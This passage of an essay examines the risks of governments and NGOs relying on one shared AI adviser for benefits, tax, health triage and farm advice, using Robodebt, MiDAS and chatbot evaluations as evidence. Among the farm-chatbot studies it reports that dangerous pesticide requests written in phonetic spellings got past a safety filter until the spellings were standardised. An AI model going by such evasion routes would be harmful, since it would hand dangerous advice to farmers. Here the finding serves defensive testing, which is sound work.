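With this last result, Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared algorithm only about as good as each of the separate ones loses the information the others would have contributed. But they doubt that combining separate algorithms is always practical, because somebody still has to collect all the data and build all the models.

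Another objection to a single shared adviser is lost exploration, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling. Suppose that one of two wheat varieties is better, but does badly in its first few trials by chance. An adviser who always recommends the variety with the best record will stop recommending the better one, so no new harvests will correct the mistake. If ten advisers keep separate records, some of them will probably see the better variety do well. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better option than one with several separate records.

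### Advice has no fixed number of places

The argument about 90 jobs fails for most public advice, where a shared error can harm everyone it reaches. Child benefit has no quota, and neither does advice on when to send a patient to hospital or how much pesticide is safe. If an assistant wrongly tells 10,000 eligible parents that they don't qualify, no other 10,000 parents receive the money instead.

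Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, since an applicant is then more likely to find work when the firms use different algorithms. They answer that this version simply assumes more jobs. That is a fair reply about hiring, but a benefit works like the fixed-threshold case, because the state owes it to everyone who meets the conditions.

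Second opinions are valuable when eligibility depends on a fixed threshold. If each adviser wrongly turns away 10 per cent of eligible parents and their errors are independent, an eligible parent who asks three advisers has a 0.1 per cent chance of being turned away by all three. If the three advisers rely on one model that gives them all the same answer about that parent, the chance is still 10 per cent.

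Having more advisers also raises the chance that at least one gives a wrong "yes". Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of telling a seriously ill patient that it is safe to wait. A patient who asks three independent advisers, hoping to hear this, has a 27 per cent chance of hearing it at least once. Whether several advisers are safer depends on whether a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" does more harm, and on which answer people act on.

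One shared adviser misleads no more people on average than many advisers would, if everyone asks once and the error rate is the same. Adding a second model may not help, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Some of Hedden and Raghavan's other replies apply better than others to a government assistant. They expect competition to limit the damage in hiring, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Few organisations have a similar commercial reason to look for parents whom a government assistant has wrongly discouraged.

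Models that give advice can also be combined, but the simulation assumed that the firms' errors were independent. If a group is missing from the training data, every model in the combination can be wrong about it. Cohen and colleagues give the chance that a group is missing as (1−p)^m, where p is the group's share of the population and m is the number of people in the sample. A group that makes up one person in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 and a 0.7 per cent chance with a sample of 50,000.

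Lost exploration is a bigger problem for farm advice than for hiring. Every farmer in a district can plant the same seed and leave the others untested, whereas firms can't all hire the top candidate and have to try others. An operator could reduce the problem by deliberately varying its recommendations and recording the harvests, and farmers who ignore the advice also provide some of the missing evidence. The objection hardly matters for tax and benefits, because the law sets the right answer and no experiment is needed to find it.

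### How often human advisers are wrong

A shared assistant may replace human advisers who are often wrong themselves. For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors called the agency's tax helplines 167 times with general questions. Staff accurately answered 17 per cent of the questions on individual tax, 56 per cent of those on benefits and 54 per cent of those on business tax.

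The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) objects that the 17 per cent figure rests on only 50 calls, and reports 92 per cent accuracy from the agency's own review of more than 100,000 recordings a year. Much of the gap comes from the type of question. About 80 per cent of calls concern the caller's own account, and when the auditors checked a sample of recordings, staff were right on 93 per cent of account questions about individual tax but only 50 per cent of general ones. An assistant without access to personal records would be answering general questions.

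Callers could not easily protect themselves by asking again. The auditors' calls about individual tax lasted 52 minutes on average, including the wait, so three calls would take over two and a half hours. If each answer independently had a 17 per cent chance of being right, three calls would produce at least one right answer only 43 per cent of the time, and the caller would still not know which one it was. In 2024–25 the agency also sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the choice of speaking to anyone.

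The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests that the official adviser may not be the best one available. People had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions by late 2025, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025).

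England's NHS 111 health helpline is an example of people sharing a tool. Its call handlers have no medical training, and they all follow the same software script. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 calls that handlers had passed to clinicians, usually nurses, for a second assessment.

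The handlers were very cautious. They rated 70,428 of these patients as needing care within two hours, and only 21 per cent of those patients went to an emergency department in the next day. Clinicians gave that rating to 19,984 patients, of whom 46 per cent went. But the handlers' caution also caught more of the patients who did go. They had rated 93.5 per cent of them as needing care within six hours, compared with 80.4 per cent for the clinicians. (Hospital visits are only a rough measure of need, since some people stay at home against advice and others go unnecessarily.)

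The clinicians also shared a software package, but they used their own judgement, and their results varied widely. Sexton and colleagues looked at how often each clinician gave a non-urgent rating to a patient who was then admitted to hospital within a day. Even without the most extreme 5 per cent of clinicians, the odds of this were about 16 times higher at one end of the range than at the other. A patient's safety therefore depended partly on who answered the call. A single model would remove much of that luck. This would be a large improvement if the model performed like the safest clinicians, but a disaster if it performed like the least safe.

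Danish evidence also suggests that advisers who share a tool can make fewer dangerous mistakes. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, had doctors assess 1,294 recorded calls. Nurses who had to use decision software told patients to wait when they needed more urgent care in 3.7 per cent of calls, compared with 7.3 per cent for general practitioners without the software. The nurses also sent more people to care they didn't need (9.1 per cent against 4.3 per cent). The nurses had different training and spent longer on calls, so the software may not explain these differences.

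Averages for human advisers can also hide serious weaknesses. A review cited in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* found telephone triage safe for 97 per cent of all patients who contacted out-of-hours care, but for only 46 per cent in studies of high-risk groups.

Many regions have only one farm adviser for more than a thousand farmers, so the realistic alternative to an AI assistant may be a neighbour, a pesticide dealer or nobody. Human advisers can also make correlated errors. They often work from the same handbook, so a misprinted dose could reach all their clients, though the mistake would spread more slowly and an experienced adviser might notice that the dose looks wrong.

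### Repairing one model or thousands of advisers

Correcting human advisers is slow. In 2024–25 the Canadian agency spent over 130,000 hours evaluating calls, but this led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, which is less than half an hour per agent. The Auditor General of Canada also found that when evaluators discovered a wrong answer, nobody corrected what the caller had been told. If an operator corrects a page in its assistant's source index, the answer improves for everyone who asks afterwards, although the operator still has to find the people who asked before.

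A simple calculation shows how much this advantage is worth. If 10,000 people a day ask a certain question and human advisers get it wrong 10 per cent of the time, the advisers mislead 365,000 people a year. An assistant that is normally right, but has a fault that misleads everyone, would have to run with that fault for 36.5 days to mislead as many. The share of the year needed to match the human advisers always equals their error rate. The fault would have to last about two weeks if they are wrong 3.7 per cent of the time, and ten months if they are wrong 83 per cent of the time, as Canadian staff were on the auditors' questions about individual tax.

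By this measure, a shared assistant can fail completely for days or weeks and still do less harm than the people it replaced. But the calculation assumes that a wrong answer does the same damage no matter how many other people receive it that day. A hospital can cope with a few needless visits a day, but not with thousands at once. Where harm grows faster than the number of people misled, an operator needs to find faults much sooner than the break-even date.

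The comparison also changes as people move to the assistant. Between March 2024 and March 2025, the number of agents on the Canada Revenue Agency's phone lines fell by 22 per cent, from 5,837 to 4,547. The agency now encourages people to try digital tools first, including a newer generative chatbot. According to its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), it planned to triple the number of web pages the chatbot could answer from to over 18,000 by early November 2025. The agency reasons that this frees the phone lines for harder questions. But if a government lets its phone lines shrink because the assistant is better on average, callers will have fewer people to turn to when the assistant is wrong for everyone.

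## When people cannot go elsewhere: evidence from automated welfare

When a government lets its phone lines shrink, the public loses a source of advice and the government loses a source of warnings. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a failing service by leaving for another provider, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit warns a firm even if no customer explains what is wrong, because sales fall. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021) quotes Hirschman's conclusion that where nobody can leave, "voice must carry the whole burden of alerting management to its failings".

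Voice does that job poorly. In a 1980 article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman noted that complaining usually takes time and effort, and sometimes costs money. Voice can become weaker still when only some people are able to leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's suggestion that a "lazy monopoly" may want its most uncomfortable critics to leave, and gives the example of private schools, which took the parents who would have pressed hardest for better public ones. Similarly, people who can afford an accountant stop using a government assistant, and its operator stops hearing from them.

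It is also unclear whether people complain more when they can't leave. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* describes a survey experiment in which people in Britain imagined that their family doctor's service had declined. Whether they had no other practice to choose from, one or four made no difference to how willing they were to complain. They were more satisfied when the practice replied, admitting the problem and promising to improve. The scenario was imaginary, but the results suggest that an operator could reduce complaints by sending a similar reply before it had fixed anything.

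In welfare, exit can even make a faulty service look better, because a benefits agency saves money when a claimant gives up, unlike a shop that loses a customer. A monopoly welfare service might therefore keep a serious fault for years while its own figures appeared to improve.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia ran into this problem on a national scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services (DHS) used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits and to recover overpayments.

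The law set each benefit payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight, but DHS used tax records of earnings over a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme divided the year's earnings by 26, assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight, and compared it with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, DHS invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they did not do so.

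Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, the picker has no work, claims unemployment benefit and correctly reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, claimants can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar they earn reduces it by 50 cents.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights picking | 13 fortnights without work |
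|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the scheme assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the picker received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850, although the picker owes nothing. The average is too low for the picking season, but that error does not cancel the debt because the picker claimed no benefit in those months.

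Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a debt of this kind. She had worked full time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student allowance. The scheme spread her wages over all twelve months.

Uneven earnings were normal for people who combined work and benefits. The welfare researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, analysed government data on people who had both benefits and earnings in a given year. Only about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment payment, and fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments, had a stable income throughout the year. More than 80 per cent of people with variable incomes had periods when their fortnightly earnings differed from their average by more than A$200. Averaging worked for people on the same wage all year, so it suited very few of those in the data.

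According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 DHS analysis, done before Robodebt began, showed that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated by hand. Officials had previously used averaging only rarely, and usually with the claimant's agreement and other evidence of steady income.

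Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. DHS collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

### Who had to prove what

Under Robodebt, DHS treated silence as agreement, and once the scheme was live, failing to respond could lead to a debt. In a DHS pilot on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60 per cent did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than DHS had assumed when it calculated the savings. Some may not have received the letters, and others may not have understood them.

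Responding was also hard. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and, during some periods, gave no phone number. DHS told people to submit payslips and bank statements online. Its reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed a payslip from a casual job five years earlier.

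Terry Carney, a law professor who heard welfare appeals as a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, objected that this reversed the burden of proof. The scheme made claimants disprove debts that the government should have had to prove. In AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), Carney pointed out that in two years the government had never presented the tribunal with its legal argument for this reversal.

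### Five years of warnings

People who understood the fault repeatedly warned DHS and the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law and policy.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | DHS officials take the references to averaging out of the proposal, and Cabinet ministers approve it in March 2015 |
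| Early 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, tells supervisors and then the head of the department that the process is flawed | The head of the department does not engage with the concerns |
| March 2017 | Carney rules that averaging is unlawful | DHS neither appeals nor stops |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, reaches the same view in draft advice to DSS | DSS pays the bill but never has the advice finalised |
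| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finds that averaging does not comply with the law | The minister receives the opinion five weeks later, and averaging stops in November |

The tribunal's rulings are the clearest test of voice, because the tribunal could overturn a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because DHS had used averaging. In another 114 cases it accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made the practice unlawful. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), Carney gives a lower figure of 220 rulings against the scheme and says the government appealed none of them. Even on the higher count, the tribunal ruled on averaging only 545 times, less than once for every 700 people with an unlawful debt.

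DHS could lose these cases without changing the scheme. The tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas a further appeal by the government would have made the arguments public. Each new claimant therefore had to argue the case from scratch, unaware that hundreds of others had won on the same point. The New Daily reports that the manager of DHS's appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (about 33 per staff member).

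The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, examined the scheme in early 2017. DSS initially held back the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false assurance that DHS had since changed the process. The Ombudsman's report in April concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

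A claimant named Masterton sued in February 2019, and DHS recalculated the debt five days later. Amato sued in June. The government tried to prevent a judgment on averaging in either case, but Masterton's case led its lawyers to recommend getting the legal opinion that finally ended the practice.

When the same error affects many people, one person's appeal against it is evidence about all of their cases. DHS used that evidence only to correct the debt of the person who had appealed. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission into the scheme concluded that a right to challenge debts one at a time could do nothing to curb a failure on this scale. The scheme might have ended sooner if an official had been required to ask, after each case DHS lost, how many other debts used the same calculation.

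### What Robodebt cost

The government set up the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. In its final report in July 2023, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. It knew of another such death and was confident there were more.

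The scheme also cost more than it saved. According to the commission's figures, as reported by the Attorney-General's Department, the government budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, saved an estimated A$406 million, and spent A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it up.

Compensation took much longer than the scheme had lasted. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The claimants appealed against this settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, with another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), so the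 average is A$3,800 each. The government will also pay up to A$60 million to administer the settlement and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would make voice more effective, including publishing important first-stage tribunal rulings and creating a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

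### Michigan, the Netherlands and Telangana

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud with no human involved. It also repeated Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks.

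The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93 per cent of them. Claimants' lawyers had exposed the pattern and sued in 2015. The agency stopped making automated findings that year, after almost two years. Michigan stopped much sooner than Australia, but did not agree a US$20 million settlement until 2022.

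In the Netherlands, the worst shared error was a legal interpretation. Parents had to document every childcare payment, and if they could not account for a small part of their costs, the tax authority demanded back the whole year's childcare benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model to select applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model exposed foreign nationals to the all-or-nothing rule more often, though it did not create the rule.

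The Dutch parents had voice, but it failed for a different reason. Many appealed, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the families, the National Ombudsman (in a 2017 report) and journalists drew attention to the injustice before the government changed course. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Judges can evidently share an error too, and then the right to appeal does not protect people from it.

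Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana, links people's records across government databases and has helped officials decide who may have a card for subsidised food. Its typical error was matching a person to someone else's record. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that one family lost its card because the system had confused the husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The family then had to prove that it did not own a car.

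Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, though the system came into use only around 2016 and did not cause all of them. India's Supreme Court ordered checks in 2022 after a campaigner brought the matter to it. Officials found that at least 7.5 per cent of the cancellations they had checked by that July were wrong. False matches are less strongly correlated than Robodebt's errors, because each depends on a particular pair of names. This makes them harder to notice, because one family's proof that it has no car does not help other families show that they were wrongly matched.

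### The fraud model that Amsterdam dropped

Amsterdam had the Dutch scandal in mind when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The model scored each applicant on 15 facts, which did not include nationality or gender, and was simple enough for staff to see how each fact affected the score. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

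Before using the model on real applications, the city found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch people, and adjusted the training data to correct this. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 applications over three months in 2023. This time, Dutch nationals and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding real problems. The city dropped the model in November 2023.

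The applicants, like Robodebt's victims, could not go to another welfare office. The difference was that Amsterdam did not wait for them to complain. It decided beforehand what to measure, compared the model with its own staff, and was willing to abandon a project it had spent years on. A flag also led only to an investigation by a person, so a wrong flag did not by itself create a debt. The city succeeded partly because the project was small enough for it to examine 1,600 cases closely. Such close examination would be much harder with a national assistant that answers any question in any wording.

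### When wrong advice works like a refusal

Most of these systems used fairly simple rules or statistics to make decisions or help officials make them. Robodebt could lead the government to withhold benefits, seize tax refunds and stop people from leaving the country. A chatbot such as GOV.UK Chat gives advice that people can ignore, so a wrong answer does not have the same force.

Anyone who knew the Robodebt rule could also show with a calculator why it was wrong, and the same demonstration worked for every claimant with irregular earnings. A language model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so two people misled by an assistant about the same benefit may not realise that they have the same complaint.

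Advice comes closest to a decision when it stops someone from applying. A parent who reads "you are not eligible" and never claims has no refusal to appeal and may never learn that anything went wrong, whereas Robodebt's victims at least knew that the government was demanding money from them.

Suppose that 100,000 eligible people apply to an agency and it wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, or 2,000 people. If one in twenty appeals, a tribunal will see 100 similar cases, and a good lawyer or an attentive official could spot the pattern. Now suppose that the agency decides every claim correctly, but an assistant wrongly tells the same 2,000 people not to apply. If half of them believe it, 1,000 people go without the benefit and the tribunal sees no cases. The other 1,000 apply anyway, get their money and have little reason to report the bad advice. The agency's records would show no wrong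 refusals, and its spending would fall.

A wrong "yes" is much more visible than a wrong "no". Somebody who applies because of it is refused, or later told to repay the money, and has good reason to be angry with the assistant. Complaints would therefore be mostly about too much encouragement, and an operator that adjusted its assistant mainly in response to them could make it more and more discouraging over time, without anyone intending to reduce claims.

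How many people give up depends on the benefit. A doubtful parent may still fill in a ten-minute form, but if applying requires a medical report and a day off work, an official-looking "no" could stop them from applying. It also depends on whether people hear about the benefit from someone else. A midwife or a neighbour may mention child benefit to a new parent, but few people will hear by chance about a small grant for carers. The loss becomes permanent when the law does not allow late claims.

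Under American social security rules, the agency can backdate a claim if wrong information from one of its employees led someone not to apply, provided there is evidence of what the employee said. The rule was written with human staff in mind, so a claimant misled by a chatbot would have to argue that it applied. A saved conversation would be better evidence than the memory of a phone call, but people who do not know they were misled have no reason to save the conversation.

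### Language models in welfare offices

There is much less evidence about language models in welfare agencies than about these older systems. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped several AI prototypes, including one to help jobcentre staff. The department was also using an AI tool to pick out letters from vulnerable people among the thousands it receives each day. If such a tool misses an urgent letter, the writer waits longer without knowing why, though the tool has not refused anyone money.

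Nevada has gone further towards using a model to make decisions. In 2024 its unemployment agency arranged for a Google language model to draft rulings on appeals, which a human referee would then check. The referee can reject a draft, which makes the system very different from MiDAS. But this protects claimants only if referees with a backlog have time to read the evidence themselves, and a plan to produce rulings in minutes rather than hours leaves them less time to do so. The danger would be greater if an agency used the same model to advise claimants or draft refusals and also to draft rulings on their appeals. The same misreading could then cause someone to lose a benefit and be used in the draft ruling to justify upholding the refusal.

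## Late harm and common response: evidence from farm advice

A farmer who doubts a recommended sowing date has to plant the crop and wait, whereas a parent who doubts an assistant's answer about child benefit can check it on GOV.UK the same day. Even then, a poor harvest may be due to the advice, the weather, the seed or pests from a neighbour's land. Correct advice can also do harm if so many farmers follow it that they drive down the price on which it was based.

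### Why bad farm advice goes unnoticed

IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026) warns that a farmer can lose the whole crop to a wrong pesticide dose. A loss that large is visible, but if an assistant understates how long to wait between the last spraying and the harvest, the crop looks healthy and sells normally, and the residue affects whoever eats it.

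Smaller losses are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between harvests. Suppose bad advice cuts a farm's yield by 10 per cent, and yields normally vary with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average. Even with good advice, a farmer has a 37 per cent chance of a harvest at least 10 per cent below average, so one poor year is almost no evidence that the advice was bad. A researcher would need to compare about 140 farmers who followed the advice with 140 similar farmers who didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

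That is a modest survey, but the two groups must live near each other so that they have had the same weather. This makes the effects of an assistant's advice harder to measure as more people in a district rely on it by default. If everyone there uses the same assistant, there is nobody to compare them with.

An experienced extension worker (an official who advises farmers in person) might notice similar damage in several villages. But in India, the worker's judgment may also depend on AI. According to India's Press Information Bureau, more than 10,000 extension workers use the National Pest Surveillance System, which identifies pests from photographs and suggests treatments.

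Some farmers protect themselves by trying advice on a small plot first. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe Kenyan users who did this before they trusted the chatbot, which the development organisation Digital Green runs. A trial plot works for a new maize variety, but it takes a season, and a farmer with armyworms can't wait that long.

Few users may still be using the app at harvest, when they could complain about bad advice. Digital Green reports that 14.8 per cent of its most active Kenyan users were still using the latest version of its app, Farmer.Chat, in week ten, up from 8.7 per cent with the previous version. Most crops take longer than ten weeks to mature. The app lets users rate each answer with a thumb up or down, but most who rate an answer straight away can only judge how it sounds.

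### Errors in hearing the question

Errors can occur before the model starts to answer a spoken question. Farmer.Chat turns speech into text, translates it into English, searches its documents, writes an answer, translates that back and reads it aloud. Its developers chose to translate through English because answers written directly in the farmer's language were worse. If each of these six steps worked 97 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, about one question in six would be affected by at least one error.

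Unusual spelling causes similar trouble. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) describe a Bengali farm assistant from North South University in Dhaka that is meant to refer dangerous requests to a human helpline. They wrote 85 such requests in the indirect or phonetic forms that people use when they type Bengali in Latin letters, such as "parakwat" for the weedkiller paraquat. A filter that recognized only formal English and Bengali script stopped one of the 85. Once software had converted the spellings to standard terms, the filter stopped all 85 and let through 15 harmless questions. Farmers may spell less predictably than the researchers did, and the team has not measured how well the assistant's six dialect settings work.

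Farmers also leave out necessary details. Of 200 real requests for treatment advice, 30 did not name the crop. KrishokTech prompts farmers for the crop before it searches, because many diseases have similar symptoms and the right dose for one plant may be wrong for another. When the team ran 400 difficult questions without restricting the search to one crop, 146 searches returned at least one passage about a different crop. A filter removed every passage about another crop that it could identify from its list of crop names, but a manual check of 30 results found four that mentioned plants missing from the list.

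### Scoring advice fact by fact

By 2024, Farmer.Chat had answered over 300,000 questions from more than 15,000 farmers and other users in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, according to its developers. (Their figures for the four countries add up to about 276,000.) It gave an answer, right or wrong, to roughly 75 per cent of questions, and two-thirds of its failures to answer came from gaps in its documents. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Question Answering with Multilingual LLMs* (2025) called such systems promising but said that nobody had evaluated them quantitatively.

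The service has since grown far beyond a pilot. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) put it at over one million users in five countries in February 2026, though the Rockefeller Foundation describes the milestone as one million installs, a weaker claim. The foundation also reports more than 10 million questions, and Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* gives over three million for India alone.

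Digital Green's *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed test. The researchers started with 11,966 questions from farmers. Experts corrected the answers, and software divided the corrected answers into 110,723 facts, such as "apply the first dose 21 days after transplanting". The researchers kept back 1,197 questions for testing and divided each model's answers into facts in the same way. They measured recall, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the answer, and precision, the share of the answer's facts that matched the experts'.

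GPT-4o Mini, a cheap OpenAI model, had a recall of 26.2 per cent, so it left out about three-quarters of what the experts would have told the farmer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, raised its recall to 50.3 per cent but lowered its precision from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent. The highest recall of any model in the study was 58.7 per cent. Precision counts a true statement against the model if the experts did not include it, so a precision of 53.3 per cent does not mean that nearly half the facts were false.

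Singh and colleagues accept the loss of precision because they think omitting a dose or a safety warning is riskier than including a slightly imprecise one. That is reasonable for warnings but doubtful for doses, because a farmer may use a wrong dose that the advice gives but may check the label if it gives none.

The researchers therefore also looked for answers that contradicted the experts' facts. In their example, the experts recommend 0.5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water and the model recommends 5 ml. On 200 pesticide questions, the contradiction rate was 3.2 per cent for the ordinary models and 1.4 per cent for the fine-tuned ones, whose answers a second model had reworded for farmers. That is about six contradictions compared with three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

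The researchers also used FActScore, a general-purpose fact-checker that compares statements with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o Mini's score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 after fine-tuning. Yet agricultural experts who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the fine-tuned version in 203 of 308 cases. An operator who relied on FActScore could have rejected the version that experts preferred.

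The test used English questions about farming in one Indian state, Bihar. The models were old by late 2026 and worked without retrieval, which official assistants generally use, so a current system would probably score higher. The researchers did not test whether better scores led to better harvests.

### Invented chemicals

Retrieval reduces invented advice, but the models in another study still invented some when given the right page. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested six models in Bengali on about 350 questions about treating crops, with reference answers from official publications. Each model answered once from memory and once with the correct passage supplied, to simulate perfect retrieval. An answer counted as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the reference.

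| Model | Correct from memory | Invented chemical advice from memory | Correct with the passage | Invented chemical advice with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
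| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned) | 35.6% | 9.0% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

Llama and Qwen look safest when answering from memory, but mainly because they rarely recommended a treatment. When given the reference passage, they answered more often but also invented more chemicals. Some of these "invented" chemicals may be legitimate alternatives that the passage didn't mention, so the last column probably overstates the danger. At these rates, though, a helpline that answered 10,000 pesticide questions a day would give about 400 to 700 answers with chemical advice that its source did not support.

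None of the six is a leading model by late 2026 standards, but small models are still relevant because services for poor farmers have to be cheap. Digital Green, for example, says it fine-tunes efficient models such as GPT-4o Mini to keep costs down. Reza and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning made their own model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, so a team that trains a model only to give better answers could make it more dangerous on questions it should decline.

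### One dose through a checker

KrishokTech, the Dhaka assistant with the spelling filter, uses a separate program to check doses after the model writes its draft. The team recorded how the system handled a question about potato blight, a disease that can destroy the crop.

1. The software standardises the spelling and looks for dangerous requests. A question about paraquat would stop here, and the farmer would see a helpline number.
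2. It finds the word "potato" in the question. If the farmer had attached a photograph of rice, the software would ask which crop the question was about.
3. It searches about 2,100 passages from Bangladeshi government guidance and leaves out those that are only about other crops.
4. The language model drafts an answer. In the recorded case, the draft contains a dose ten times the permitted level.
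5. The checker finds the dose and compares it with the retrieved passage and the official range. It deletes the sentence and sends the farmer the rest of the answer, along with a panel that shows what it removed and the passage that supports the remaining advice.

The farmer is now safe from a tenfold overdose, but the crop still has blight and the farmer hasn't been told what dose to use. The farmer might read the label, ask a pesticide dealer or guess. The team did not study what farmers do next.

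In a first test, the researchers inserted 118 dosage errors into 38 correct answers. The checker caught 114 of the errors and rejected none of the original answers. In a larger test, built from 88 passages of official guidance, it caught 296 of 350 inserted errors (84.6 per cent). Its performance depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 100% (76 of 76) |
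| Dose too low | 100% (67 of 67) |
| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented waiting time before harvest | 65% |

A program can easily compare a number with a range. It did worst on the waiting time before harvest, where a farmer is least likely to notice an error.

If such a checker caught 84.6 per cent of the invented advice in the KrishokChat test, the 400 to 700 bad answers a day would fall to between 60 and 110. This estimate is rough because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to catch. The checker covers only doses and related figures, so it would approve the correct dose for the wrong disease. If the official handbook contained a misprint, it would hold answers to the misprinted figure.

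A correct dose can still get lost on the way to a basic phone. Reza and colleagues shortened 100 long pieces of advice to fit into 160 characters. Simply cutting off the end preserved both the dose and the chemical's name in 14 cases, while a program designed to keep them preserved both in 61. (The scoring software could recognise a chemical in only 67 of the originals.)

### The accuracy of India's official assistants

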